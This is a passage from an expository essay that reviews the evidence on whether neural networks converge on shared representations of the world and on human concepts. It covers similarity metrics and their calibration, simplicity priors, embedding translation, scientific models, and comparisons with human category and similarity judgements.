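Balestriero and LeCun extended the theory to observations that contain irrelevant detail, such as the wording of a photograph's caption. Two people's captions of a photograph have little in common except the scene. Two partly masked copies of one caption also share its wording, so a network trained on them may use dimensions to represent wording, which has no counterpart in the picture. They tested this by training text networks on the same captions in different ways and fitting a single rotation between each network and DINOv2, a vision model. The network trained on pairs of different captions picked the right caption from 1,000 for 24.6% of photographs, compared with 13.3% for the one trained on masked copies and 11.8% for the one trained on next-word prediction. On web text, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many samples as training on different descriptions of one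 image to reach the same agreement with DINOv2.

In the theorem, convergence depends on which observations count as views of the same thing, and choosing them is much like choosing a relevance variable. People made that choice for the captions, which they wrote and grouped by photograph. An experiment with video suggests that sharing a rule for pairing observations matters more for convergence than having a good rule. Image networks that learned from crops of a single frame agreed slightly more with DINOv2 than those that learned from different frames of a clip, even though different frames make better pairs by the theory's standards. DINOv2 had also learned from crops.

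Bangachev and colleagues offer a different account, in which networks share a list of attributes. In their model, every object has a small set of these attributes, and a network represents the object as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute. An apple's vector might combine directions for fruit, roundness and edibility. The directions and weights vary between networks. Objects with many attributes in common are still close together in any good network, even if the overall geometry differs. This fits an EPFL group's finding in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that networks agree mainly on local neighbourhoods.

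To test the model, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract separate features from 30 kinds of representation. The features usually agreed better across networks than the original vectors did, especially between text and images. Agreement was also higher for common words than for rare ones, as expected if scarce data made representations noisy. However, the model assumes a universal list of attributes and doesn't explain why networks with different data or needs would learn that list.

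### Simple in which language?

Algorithmic information theory measures the simplicity of some data $x$ by $K_U(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that makes computer $U$ print it. The choice of computer, or programming language, obviously affects the length. The invariance theorem limits how much:

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV} \quad \text{for every } x.$$

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with LISP and Python. If the shortest Python program for $x$ has 5,000 bits, a LISP programmer can write a Python interpreter in LISP and attach the Python program. The resulting LISP program is 5,000 bits plus the length of the interpreter, and the same interpreter works for every $x$. A LISP interpreter written in Python gives the corresponding bound in the other direction, which completes the proof.

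The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows why a constant can matter. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that the next one will be blue. Green is simpler than grue for us, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if already observed, green if not) would have to define green as "grue if observed, otherwise bleen".

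*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies the riddle to Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives each program of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. In ordinary Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter. Seeing ten zeros doesn't favor either program, since both print them. If the longer program is 20 bits longer on each machine, Python makes endless zeros about a million times more likely than the switch to ones, and the gruesome machine makes the switch about a million times more likely.

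With enough data, the constant stops mattering for prediction. The total losses of the ideal predictors for two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence, and even a million bits is small next to a trillion words of text. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine therefore matters only for short sequences, and that supplying plenty of background knowledge largely solves this problem. In Goodman's riddle, for example, observing one emerald after the switch would show whether emeralds are green or grue.

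But networks also receive inputs that their training data does not show how to classify, such as the speckled image that a search for the highest "apple" score would find. More ordinary photographs would not distinguish between two hypotheses that differ only on such inputs, so the choice still depends on which is simpler for the network to represent.

The theorem also applies only to the lengths of programs, not to their contents. If one program has 1,000 bits and another has 1,010, a change of language with a constant of 20 bits can make the second program the shorter one. The two programs might use different latent variables, as Alice and Bob did, so learners with different description languages could end up with different concepts.

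Real learners also fall short of the ideal predictor, which no computer can run. Neth shows that computable approximations to it need not converge on the same predictions, even with unlimited data. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) bounds the error of trained approximations when the test uses a different machine from the one that generated the training data. The bound includes the training error multiplied by $4^c$, so a constant $c$ of only 10 bits multiplies that error by about a million. This is a worst case, but it shows that a small constant isn't automatically harmless.

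The problem can be worse for systems that act. A predictor sees the next symbol regardless of its guess, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes choices of machine that make an idealised agent misbehave drastically. Requiring a short interpreter on some standard machine might rule out such choices, but someone then has to choose the standard, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

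A neural network's description language consists of its architecture and its optimiser. Researchers can study the architecture's contribution by setting a network's weights at random and recording which functions result. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that for networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of artificial neuron, the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity increases. With another kind of neuron, tanh, researchers could considerably change the strength of this bias towards simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found a preference for smooth functions in ReLU networks but not in networks with sigmoidal neurons. The preference also depended on the network's depth and the size of its weights. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that simplicity bias can be a handicap, for example when a network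 has to reproduce the sharp edges in an image.

These results are consistent with different architectures favouring many of the same simple functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the theoretical limit on a function's probability depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network. A constant function is simple in almost any description language. The choice of language matters more when moderately complicated hypotheses are similarly simple, and most interesting concepts are probably moderately complicated. Simplicity bias is therefore a good reason to expect networks with similar architectures and optimisers to converge, but a weaker reason to expect networks to converge with brains.

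### Shared human data

Networks might also agree because people made nearly all their training data. People mostly photograph and write about objects between the size of a coin and a building. A vision model and a language model can form similar concepts of a car because drivers, photographers and writers already treat cars as one kind of thing. The networks' architectures are also similar. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for human-like systems, and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

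Their derivation leaves room for this explanation. Its probabilities describe the events that were recorded, not everything that happens. Apples occur near pears in a supermarket and near ladders in an orchard, so networks trained on data from the two places would learn different similarities. If both are trained on the human internet, they can match each other perfectly and still both reflect its selection of events.

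A test of untrained networks suggests that architecture alone can produce a lot of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Randomly initialised models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and data statistics. That conclusion is too strong, because training could have replaced most of the initial similarity with a smaller amount that reflects the world. But a high score after training is not enough to show that models have learned the same things.

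The two explanations predict different results for some experiments:

| Change | If models approach the world's structure | If they share human data and designs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger networks, same human data | More agreement | More agreement |
| Rich recordings of the same events, with no human selection or captions | Agreement persists | Agreement weakens |
| A very different architecture and optimiser | Capable networks still agree | Agreement weakens |
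| Data from another physical scale, such as molecules | Agreement where the data concern the same events | Few concepts with counterparts |

Most existing comparisons are closest to the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers joined part of a network trained on pictures of objects to part of one trained on pictures of places, and the combination still worked well. This shows that the networks don't need to see the same pictures, but people took both sets of pictures. Ziyin and Chuang cite work that found no alignment between models trained on completely unrelated data, which both explanations would also predict.

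Some critics accept that different networks develop similar patterns of activity but reject the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls it unmotivated. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that this similarity does not establish what the patterns represent. If a horse in poor light produces the same activity as a dog, we can't determine from similarity scores whether that activity represents only dogs or also badly lit horses. Landau and Keren think the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

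Both explanations could be partly right, since human-made data also contain information about the world. A video of a falling apple reflects both someone's choice to film it and the way apples fall. We should expect networks to agree most robustly about things like falling apples, where physics allows few good summaries, and less about categories that depend on what people chose to record.

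## How much do networks converge with one another?

Shared physics and shared human data could both make networks converge, but how much they have converged depends a good deal on the measure. Researchers mostly use two scores, which can rank the same pairs of networks in opposite orders.

### Two ways to score agreement

Suppose that three tiny networks each place six things on a line. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.)

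| Network | Apple | Pear | Toaster | Kettle | Robin | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 16 | 21 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the fraction of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that two networks share, averaged over all items. With $k = 1$, A and B score 1 because every item has the same nearest neighbour in both, even though B puts the birds between the fruit and the appliances. A and C score only 0.33 because only the apple and the sparrow have the same nearest neighbour in both.

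Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all pairs of items at once. Let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of one network's vectors for items $i$ and $j$, after subtracting that network's average vector from each, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same quantity for the other network. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The CKA score is 1 if the two tables of similarities are the same up to an overall scale. Here the ranking reverses, with A and B scoring 0.25 and A and C scoring 0.91. Items far from the centre have the largest inner products and dominate the sums, so CKA mostly reflects the broad layout, while the nearest-neighbour score reflects how items are arranged at close range. Rotating a network's whole representation, or enlarging it evenly, changes neither score.

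### The 2024 result

Huh and colleagues based their main evidence on nearest neighbours, the items a model represents as most similar to a given item. They first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on more visual tasks tended to have the same neighbours for each photograph, while weak models differed from one another.

Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They scored each pair of models on whether captions that the language model represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision model represented as similar. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. Because they measured prediction in bits per byte, which is how far a model can compress text, this means that better compressors matched more closely, although these models were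 usually also larger.

The agreement was still low. With $k = 10$, the highest score was 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two in ten neighbours. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

### How much agreement comes from chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) showed that bigger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. One reason is width, the number of dimensions in a network's vectors. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. If two networks gave every item an unrelated random vector, each item would resemble itself and almost nothing else in both networks, and CKA would count this as agreement. With $n$ items and $d$ dimensions, noise spread evenly in all directions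 scores about $d/(d+n)$. That is 0.5 when there are as many dimensions as items, and the widest models in the 2024 comparison had eight times as many dimensions as items. Real representations are less evenly spread, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width. The chance score for comparing each item's $k$ nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width.

Depth inflates both scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs, while comparing a 40-layer network with an 80-layer one gives 3,200. With more pairs, the best match tends to score higher by chance.

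Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the pictures and rerunning the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers. They then rescale the scores so that the score only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. For example, if that threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. These figures measure how steadily agreement rises with capability, not how many neighbours the models share. A version of CKA that responds only to close-range distances showed no agreement after calibration. The researchers therefore proposed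 an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks increasingly agree on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is weaker evidence of global convergence, but it doesn't show that there is none.

### From a thousand pictures to millions

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two things may be neighbours only because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the same queries and looking for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the text–image score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. In their example, the query is a photograph of a car. In a large collection, a vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same model of car in any pose, so the two results can differ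 even though both are sensible.

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection this size. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. So fine distinctions are stable enough for two models to share when both work with the same kind of data.

The text–image score also held steady as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of its size, about the same proportion as ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement in the earlier studies was really agreement about broad categories.

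Poor captions only partly explain why language and vision models agree less than vision models agree with one another. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write captions of up to 500 words for labelled photographs. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. On CKA, text–image pairs reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models. On a stricter score based on the ranking of all pairwise distances, they reached 51–58%. For distances within a single category, the figure was 77–85%, so the models seem to share more than a list of categories.

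Agreement between language and vision models may also be levelling off as language models become more capable. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the 2024 study. When they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the earlier trend predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by how well the models predicted ordinary text. They did not use newer vision models, so the vision models could be what limits agreement.

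### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing nearest-neighbour scores with CKA changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Separating these differences required a global score that ignores exact distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. For the tiny network A, the tree links each item to the next along the line, from apple to sparrow. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of language and vision models, this score rose with model size after calibration, much as the neighbour score did.

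You and colleagues then made both scores depend on distance by giving less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the networks. At the most tolerant setting, a 10% difference in length reduces the credit by only 9%, and the local and global scores fell to 86% and 83% of their original values. At a setting a hundred times stricter, they fell to less than 6%. Stricter scoring can only lower the total, but it also shrank the advantage of larger models, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on relations at both scales, and much less on distances.

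### Where the studies conflict

None of the three groups found that exact distances match between text and image models, but all three found agreement well above chance about which things belong together. Gröger and colleagues limit the convergence to local neighbourhoods, while You and colleagues extend it to the overall structure. Koepke and colleagues dispute that a neighbourhood of ten items in a thousand is local in any interesting sense, and they doubt that the agreement will keep growing.

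Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, re-examined all three studies and found problems with each. A spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. The trees of the tiny networks A and B share three links out of five, but all three are nearest-neighbour links, and the two layouts are otherwise quite different. In the real models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but showed no established trend with size. The spanning trees are therefore weak evidence for global convergence.

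Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the collapse in large collections to scale. A query's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of millions than in a collection of a thousand, so the test becomes harder as the collection grows. Scale explains part of the collapse but not all of it, because models of the same modality passed the harder test much more often. Text and image models also organise fine detail differently.

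Their third criticism is that calibrating CKA can remove a real trend along with a false one, because the chance score for the best pair of layers depends on how many directions a network's vectors effectively use. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether the broad layout converges.

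A proof for a simple kind of contrastive learner shows that networks trained with two different objectives can agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. This would explain why relations match better than geometry. However, several predictions from the same theory failed on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that judging a claim of convergence requires specifying what is being compared and which differences are ignored. Almost any two networks can match on a small enough sample if any linear transformation is allowed, but hardly any two will if the distances must be identical. A match on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee a match on another.

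### Are untrained networks more alike?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang found that the untrained language models scored higher than the trained ones, and they conclude that training drives models apart.

The study measured similarity with CKA, which cannot support this conclusion by itself. The scores were computed on 800 reasoning problems, without subtracting a chance score. With 3,000 dimensions and 800 items, evenly spread noise would score about 0.79, not far below the untrained models' 0.864. If training concentrates a network's vectors in fewer directions, it also lowers the chance score, so the scores for trained and untrained models may have different baselines. The study's permutation tests show that the main differences are unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but they do not correct for a difference in baselines.

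Their neighbour scores are better evidence. Untrained models shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours and trained models shared 44%, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. Width can't explain this overlap, so the untrained models really were alike. This is probably because even a network with random weights responds similarly to prompts that share words, length or format, and the problems came from four benchmarks with different formats.

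Even so, training may have replaced this similarity with another kind, based on meaning instead of wording. Comparing the neighbours in trained models with those in untrained models could test this. The average for trained models also hides large differences between layers. They scored 0.944 in the middle layers, well above the untrained average, but only 0.274 in the later layers, which prepare the answer.

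They also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), which is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks agree because they are getting closer to the truth. The neighbour scores showed the same pattern. Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. Usama and Chang found that models spread their attention more evenly over the words of hard problems, which may make the models' representations less distinctive.

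### Translating without a dictionary

Similarity scores require both networks to process the same items. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. A text encoder represents each text as a vector, called an embedding, and different encoders produce embeddings that are not directly comparable. Jha and colleagues trained a network called vec2vec to translate between the embeddings of two encoders. They used a million embeddings from each encoder, and the two sets came from entirely different texts.

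The translator maps each vector into a common space and from there into the other encoder's space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that this network misclassifies as genuine. The translator must also recover the original vector after a round trip and preserve the similarities between texts. Removing either of these last two requirements reduced accuracy to zero.

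The table shows how often a translation was closer to the correct vector than to the vector of any other text in the test set. The first three rows cover pairs of text encoders built on different base models, and the last row covers CLIP, which learned partly from images.

| Test | Texts to choose from | Correct vector is the closest |
|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | 8,192 | 82–100% |
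| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Text encoder to CLIP, or the reverse | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Without matched pairs, the translator can use only the overall shape of the two clouds of vectors. Since it succeeds on ordinary text, the shapes must be similar, and distinctive enough to match vectors for the same text. This is much stronger evidence of a shared organisation than overlap among ten neighbours. The translations also preserve enough meaning for Jha and colleagues to recover some information about the content of up to 80% of a sample of company emails. They point out that a stolen database of vectors is therefore a security risk.

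The result applies mainly to encoders that learned from similar text for similar purposes. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that models of the same modality agree far better than text and image models do. The method also needs a lot of data. It found the right match 81% of the time with 50,000 vectors from one of the encoders, but only 1% of the time with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best run. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) is a later version that uses linear transformations.

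### Shared features

Two networks might also share individual features, even if they arrange whole items differently. Huh and colleagues cite a study that found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns in several vision models. But most concepts don't have a neuron to themselves, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders to separate a network's activity into features. They can then run two networks on the same inputs and look for features that are active at the same time. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies this method to language models.

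Bangachev and colleagues found a better match between features than between whole vectors. This is some of the most relevant evidence for shared concepts, because a feature for "fruit" is closer to what people mean by a concept than a position among thousands of vectors is. But with thousands of features to choose from, some will match well by luck, just as some layers do. The features also depend on the autoencoder, not only on the network. *SharedSAE* (2026), which proposes one dictionary of features for several language models, cites a paper titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". If two autoencoders find different features in a single network, a mismatch between two networks may be weak evidence that the networks themselves differ. A common dictionary avoids that problem, but training one jointly favors features that fit every model, whether or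 not each model would have yielded them separately.

### Molecules, materials and galaxies

Scientific data offer a better test of convergence than text and photographs that people made for one another. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others receive a molecule's structure written as a string of characters.

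Models that used strings and models that used atomic positions agreed more about small molecules than language and vision models did about pictures in the 2024 study. The two molecular formats carry nearly the same information, because the test molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, which the string largely determines. Text and photographs rarely correspond so closely. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures agreed almost twice as well as the small-molecule models. These results fit the theoretical argument for convergence, which requires each kind of data to record the same events without loss.

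The more accurately a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model. Some of this trend may reflect shared training data, because the test materials came from a dataset on which the best model and many of the others had trained. In general, two models with different architectures and the same training data were more alike than two models with the same architecture and different data. On small molecules, global and local similarity scores gave similar results. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations did not resemble those of the other strong models.

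The models' representations also contained almost the same information for large molecules unlike the materials that most of the models had learned from, even though nearly all the models performed poorly on them. The similarities between models now depended on architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the representations had collapsed and were missing information needed to describe these molecules. As with the hard reasoning problems, high agreement was a sign of shared limitations, so agreement alone can't show that networks have learned the structure of the world.

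Galaxies provide another check, because astronomers can measure their physical properties independently. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) ran eleven families of models on images of the same galaxies from different telescopes and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. It tested whether a linear readout of each model's vectors could recover a galaxy's mass, its star formation rate relative to that mass, and its redshift, which indicates distance. Larger models did better on average. Models that recovered these properties better from visible-light images also recovered them better from infrared ones.

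After calibration, models that encoded more of the physics agreed more on nearest neighbours, even between spectra and images, but they did not agree more on CKA. This supports Gröger and colleagues. It also partly answers the objection from Shi and colleagues, because Borrell and colleagues used one chosen layer from each model rather than searching for the best match. However, the comparison still involves human data. Nearly all the image models had learned from ordinary pictures or video and had little or no training on galaxies, so they may have applied similar visual features to an unfamiliar subject. A later study of the same data, *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), compares the models layer by layer. As its title suggests, high similarity scores do not necessarily mean that models understand the physics.

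## How closely do models' concepts match people's?

Networks that agree with one another may still have different concepts from people, so researchers compare networks with people directly, using category judgements, similarity judgements and brain recordings.

### Sorting words into categories

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how typical various things were of a category. People considered an orange an excellent example of a fruit and a squash a poor one. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined three of these studies into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared it with more than 40 language models, most with 300 million to 72 billion parameters.

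The researchers first tested whether the models group the items as people do. They used the k-means algorithm to sort each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the overlap on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that models assign to words before any further processing. It rose to about 0.55 when the researchers put each word in a short sentence and used each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

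The models' categories thus overlap substantially with people's, but the exact figures are uncertain. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the result, as it does in comparisons between networks. The average of 0.45 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where no listed model reaches 0.3 on any of the three datasets.

The overlap seems to depend on how much human text a model was trained on. When Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models matched the human categories better, although size made no difference in English. They suggest that the smaller models had been trained on too little text in the other languages. They also tracked the model OLMo-7B through its training. Agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly.

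### Typical and untypical birds

A model could group robins and penguins together as birds, as people do, without treating robins as more typical. Shani and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category word, such as "robin" to "bird". They compared the ranking with people's typicality ratings. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. On the largest of the three datasets, it was 0.16 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, 0.28 for BERT-large and 0.35 for Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

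But Llama probably contains at least as much information about which birds are typical as Word2Vec does. The word "bird" has uses of its own, so its vector need not be close to those of the most typical birds. Word2Vec's training also makes its vectors directly comparable, while a large language model can compute how things are related in later layers. Using deeper layers does not solve the problem, since the correlations were mostly no better in the layers that gave the best clusters. Still, the test shows only that typicality is hard to read from distances between vectors. A model might give sensible answers when asked which birds are typical.

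Models do much better on similarity when researchers ask them directly. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) prompted a model to list objects' features and to judge which objects in sets of three were most alike. Similarities based on the model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variance in those based on people's feature lists, and 78% of the variance in those based on people's choices among three objects. Similarities based on the model's choices accounted for 82% and 80%, respectively. The paper concludes that a model's answers are less consistent across tasks than a person's. The results don't cover typicality, but they show that a model's answers can closely reflect graded human judgements.

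### Are models better compressors than people?

The most striking claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that language models compress more efficiently than people. Shani and colleagues scored each set of categories by adding a rate and a distortion:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert e_i - \bar e_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here $X$ is an item and $C$ is its category. The distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre of its category, $\bar e_{c(i)}$. Lower totals are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories because these help with flexible reasoning.

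However, the method nearly guarantees this result, because k-means tries to minimise the average squared distance between points and their cluster centres, which is the distortion in the score. The people in the original studies gave ratings, not vectors, so their categories also have to be scored with a model's vectors.

Suppose a model places four foods on a line, with the apple at 0, the tomato at 1, the banana at 5 and the carrot at 6. K-means groups the apple with the tomato and the banana with the carrot. A person who sorts the foods into fruit and vegetables might place the apple at 0, the banana at 1, the tomato at 5 and the carrot at 6. The table shows the total score for each grouping under each set of positions.

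| Positions used | Apple with tomato, banana with carrot | Fruit and vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| The person's | 7.25 | 1.25 |

Both groupings use one bit, and each scores far better when scored with the positions that produced it. We would therefore expect the model to have an advantage in the real comparison whether or not people's categories were efficient, although this isn't guaranteed, because k-means ignores the rate and can miss the best clusters. Scoring the human categories with another model's vectors would not be fairer, because different models' distances have no common unit.

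The colour-naming studies measured distances on a map of human colour perception instead, and found human categories close to optimal. A fair test of efficiency would score both sets of categories in the model's space and in a space built from people's similarity judgements. Without such a test, the finding is not good evidence that people compress worse than models.

### Choosing the odd one out

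Psychologists can build a space of that kind by showing people three objects and asking which is least like the other two. Each object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may put the milk with the wine instead.

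The main dataset, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. It contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Random guessing would match a third of the choices, and even an ideal model could match only about two-thirds, because people often disagree.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices from language models and from multimodal models, which process images as well as text. They summarised these choices with 66 dimensions, which were mostly easy to interpret and grouped objects by meaning, much as people do. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that multimodal models' choices were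 more consistent with people's than language models' choices were. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to human ones in fundamental ways but not identical. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise found that language models' representations predicted people's choices less well than agreement between people would allow.

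These models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing about the objects. A vision network trained on labelled photographs learns from much less human description. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, one such network, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They used its vectors to work out its choices for 20 million sets of three images, then summarised those choices with 70 dimensions and people's choices with 68.

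The correlation between the network's similarities and people's was 0.55. A few pairs of dimensions matched well, with correlations up to 0.80, but most matched less closely. People's dimensions were mainly about meaning, such as whether something is food, while the network's were more often about appearance, such as being round or green, or about a mix of the two. Other networks also gave more weight to appearance than people did, though the bias was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from images with captions.

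Even closely matched dimensions could differ in important ways. The network's counterpart to the human "animal" dimension gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh, probably because these often appear in photographs of animals. The network and people also often made the same choice based on different dimensions, so agreement on a choice doesn't guarantee that they used the same concept.

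### Training networks on human similarities

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tried to close the gap by training vision models on human judgements. They fitted a linear transformation to the vectors of a large pretrained model, so that distances between the transformed vectors would predict people's choices in THINGS. The transformed model matched 61.7% of the choices in a test set, where the maximum possible for any model was about 66.7%. The researchers then used it to label new sets of three photographs, and trained other vision models to reproduce those labels.

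To test the results, they collected new human judgements on three kinds of image sets: images from broadly different categories, images from a single category, and images that tested the boundary between categories. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as most people.

| Images compared | Before training on human similarities | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
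| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

(A model can exceed the agreement among people because the target is the majority's choice, which individuals often don't share.)

Before this training, the best models already recognised category boundaries as well as people did. But one of those classifiers matched people on only 36% of the broad comparisons, barely better than chance. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Training on human similarities moved its representations of lizards closer to those of other animals. Two multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models did before this training.

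A linear transformation was enough to bring the first model close to the ceiling. Such a transformation can reweight and combine the information in a vector but can't add any, so the pretrained model must already have contained most of the information needed to predict people's choices. It weighted that information differently from people, much as the forager and the packer gave different weights to size and edibility. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find human concepts inside a network, but less so for the view that networks will organise the world as people do without learning from human judgements.

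The human similarities also improved performance in 32 of 40 tests in which a model had to learn each class from a single labelled example. They raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. This suggests that people's way of organising objects is more than an arbitrary convention, although people also chose the classes in these tests.

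### Which features do networks share with brains?

If human concepts reflect the structure of the world, the features that many different networks learn should also be the ones that brains use. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, tested this on more than 200,000 dimensions from networks that differed in their starting weights, architectures or tasks. They measured how well they could predict each dimension from other networks, and separately from brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs.

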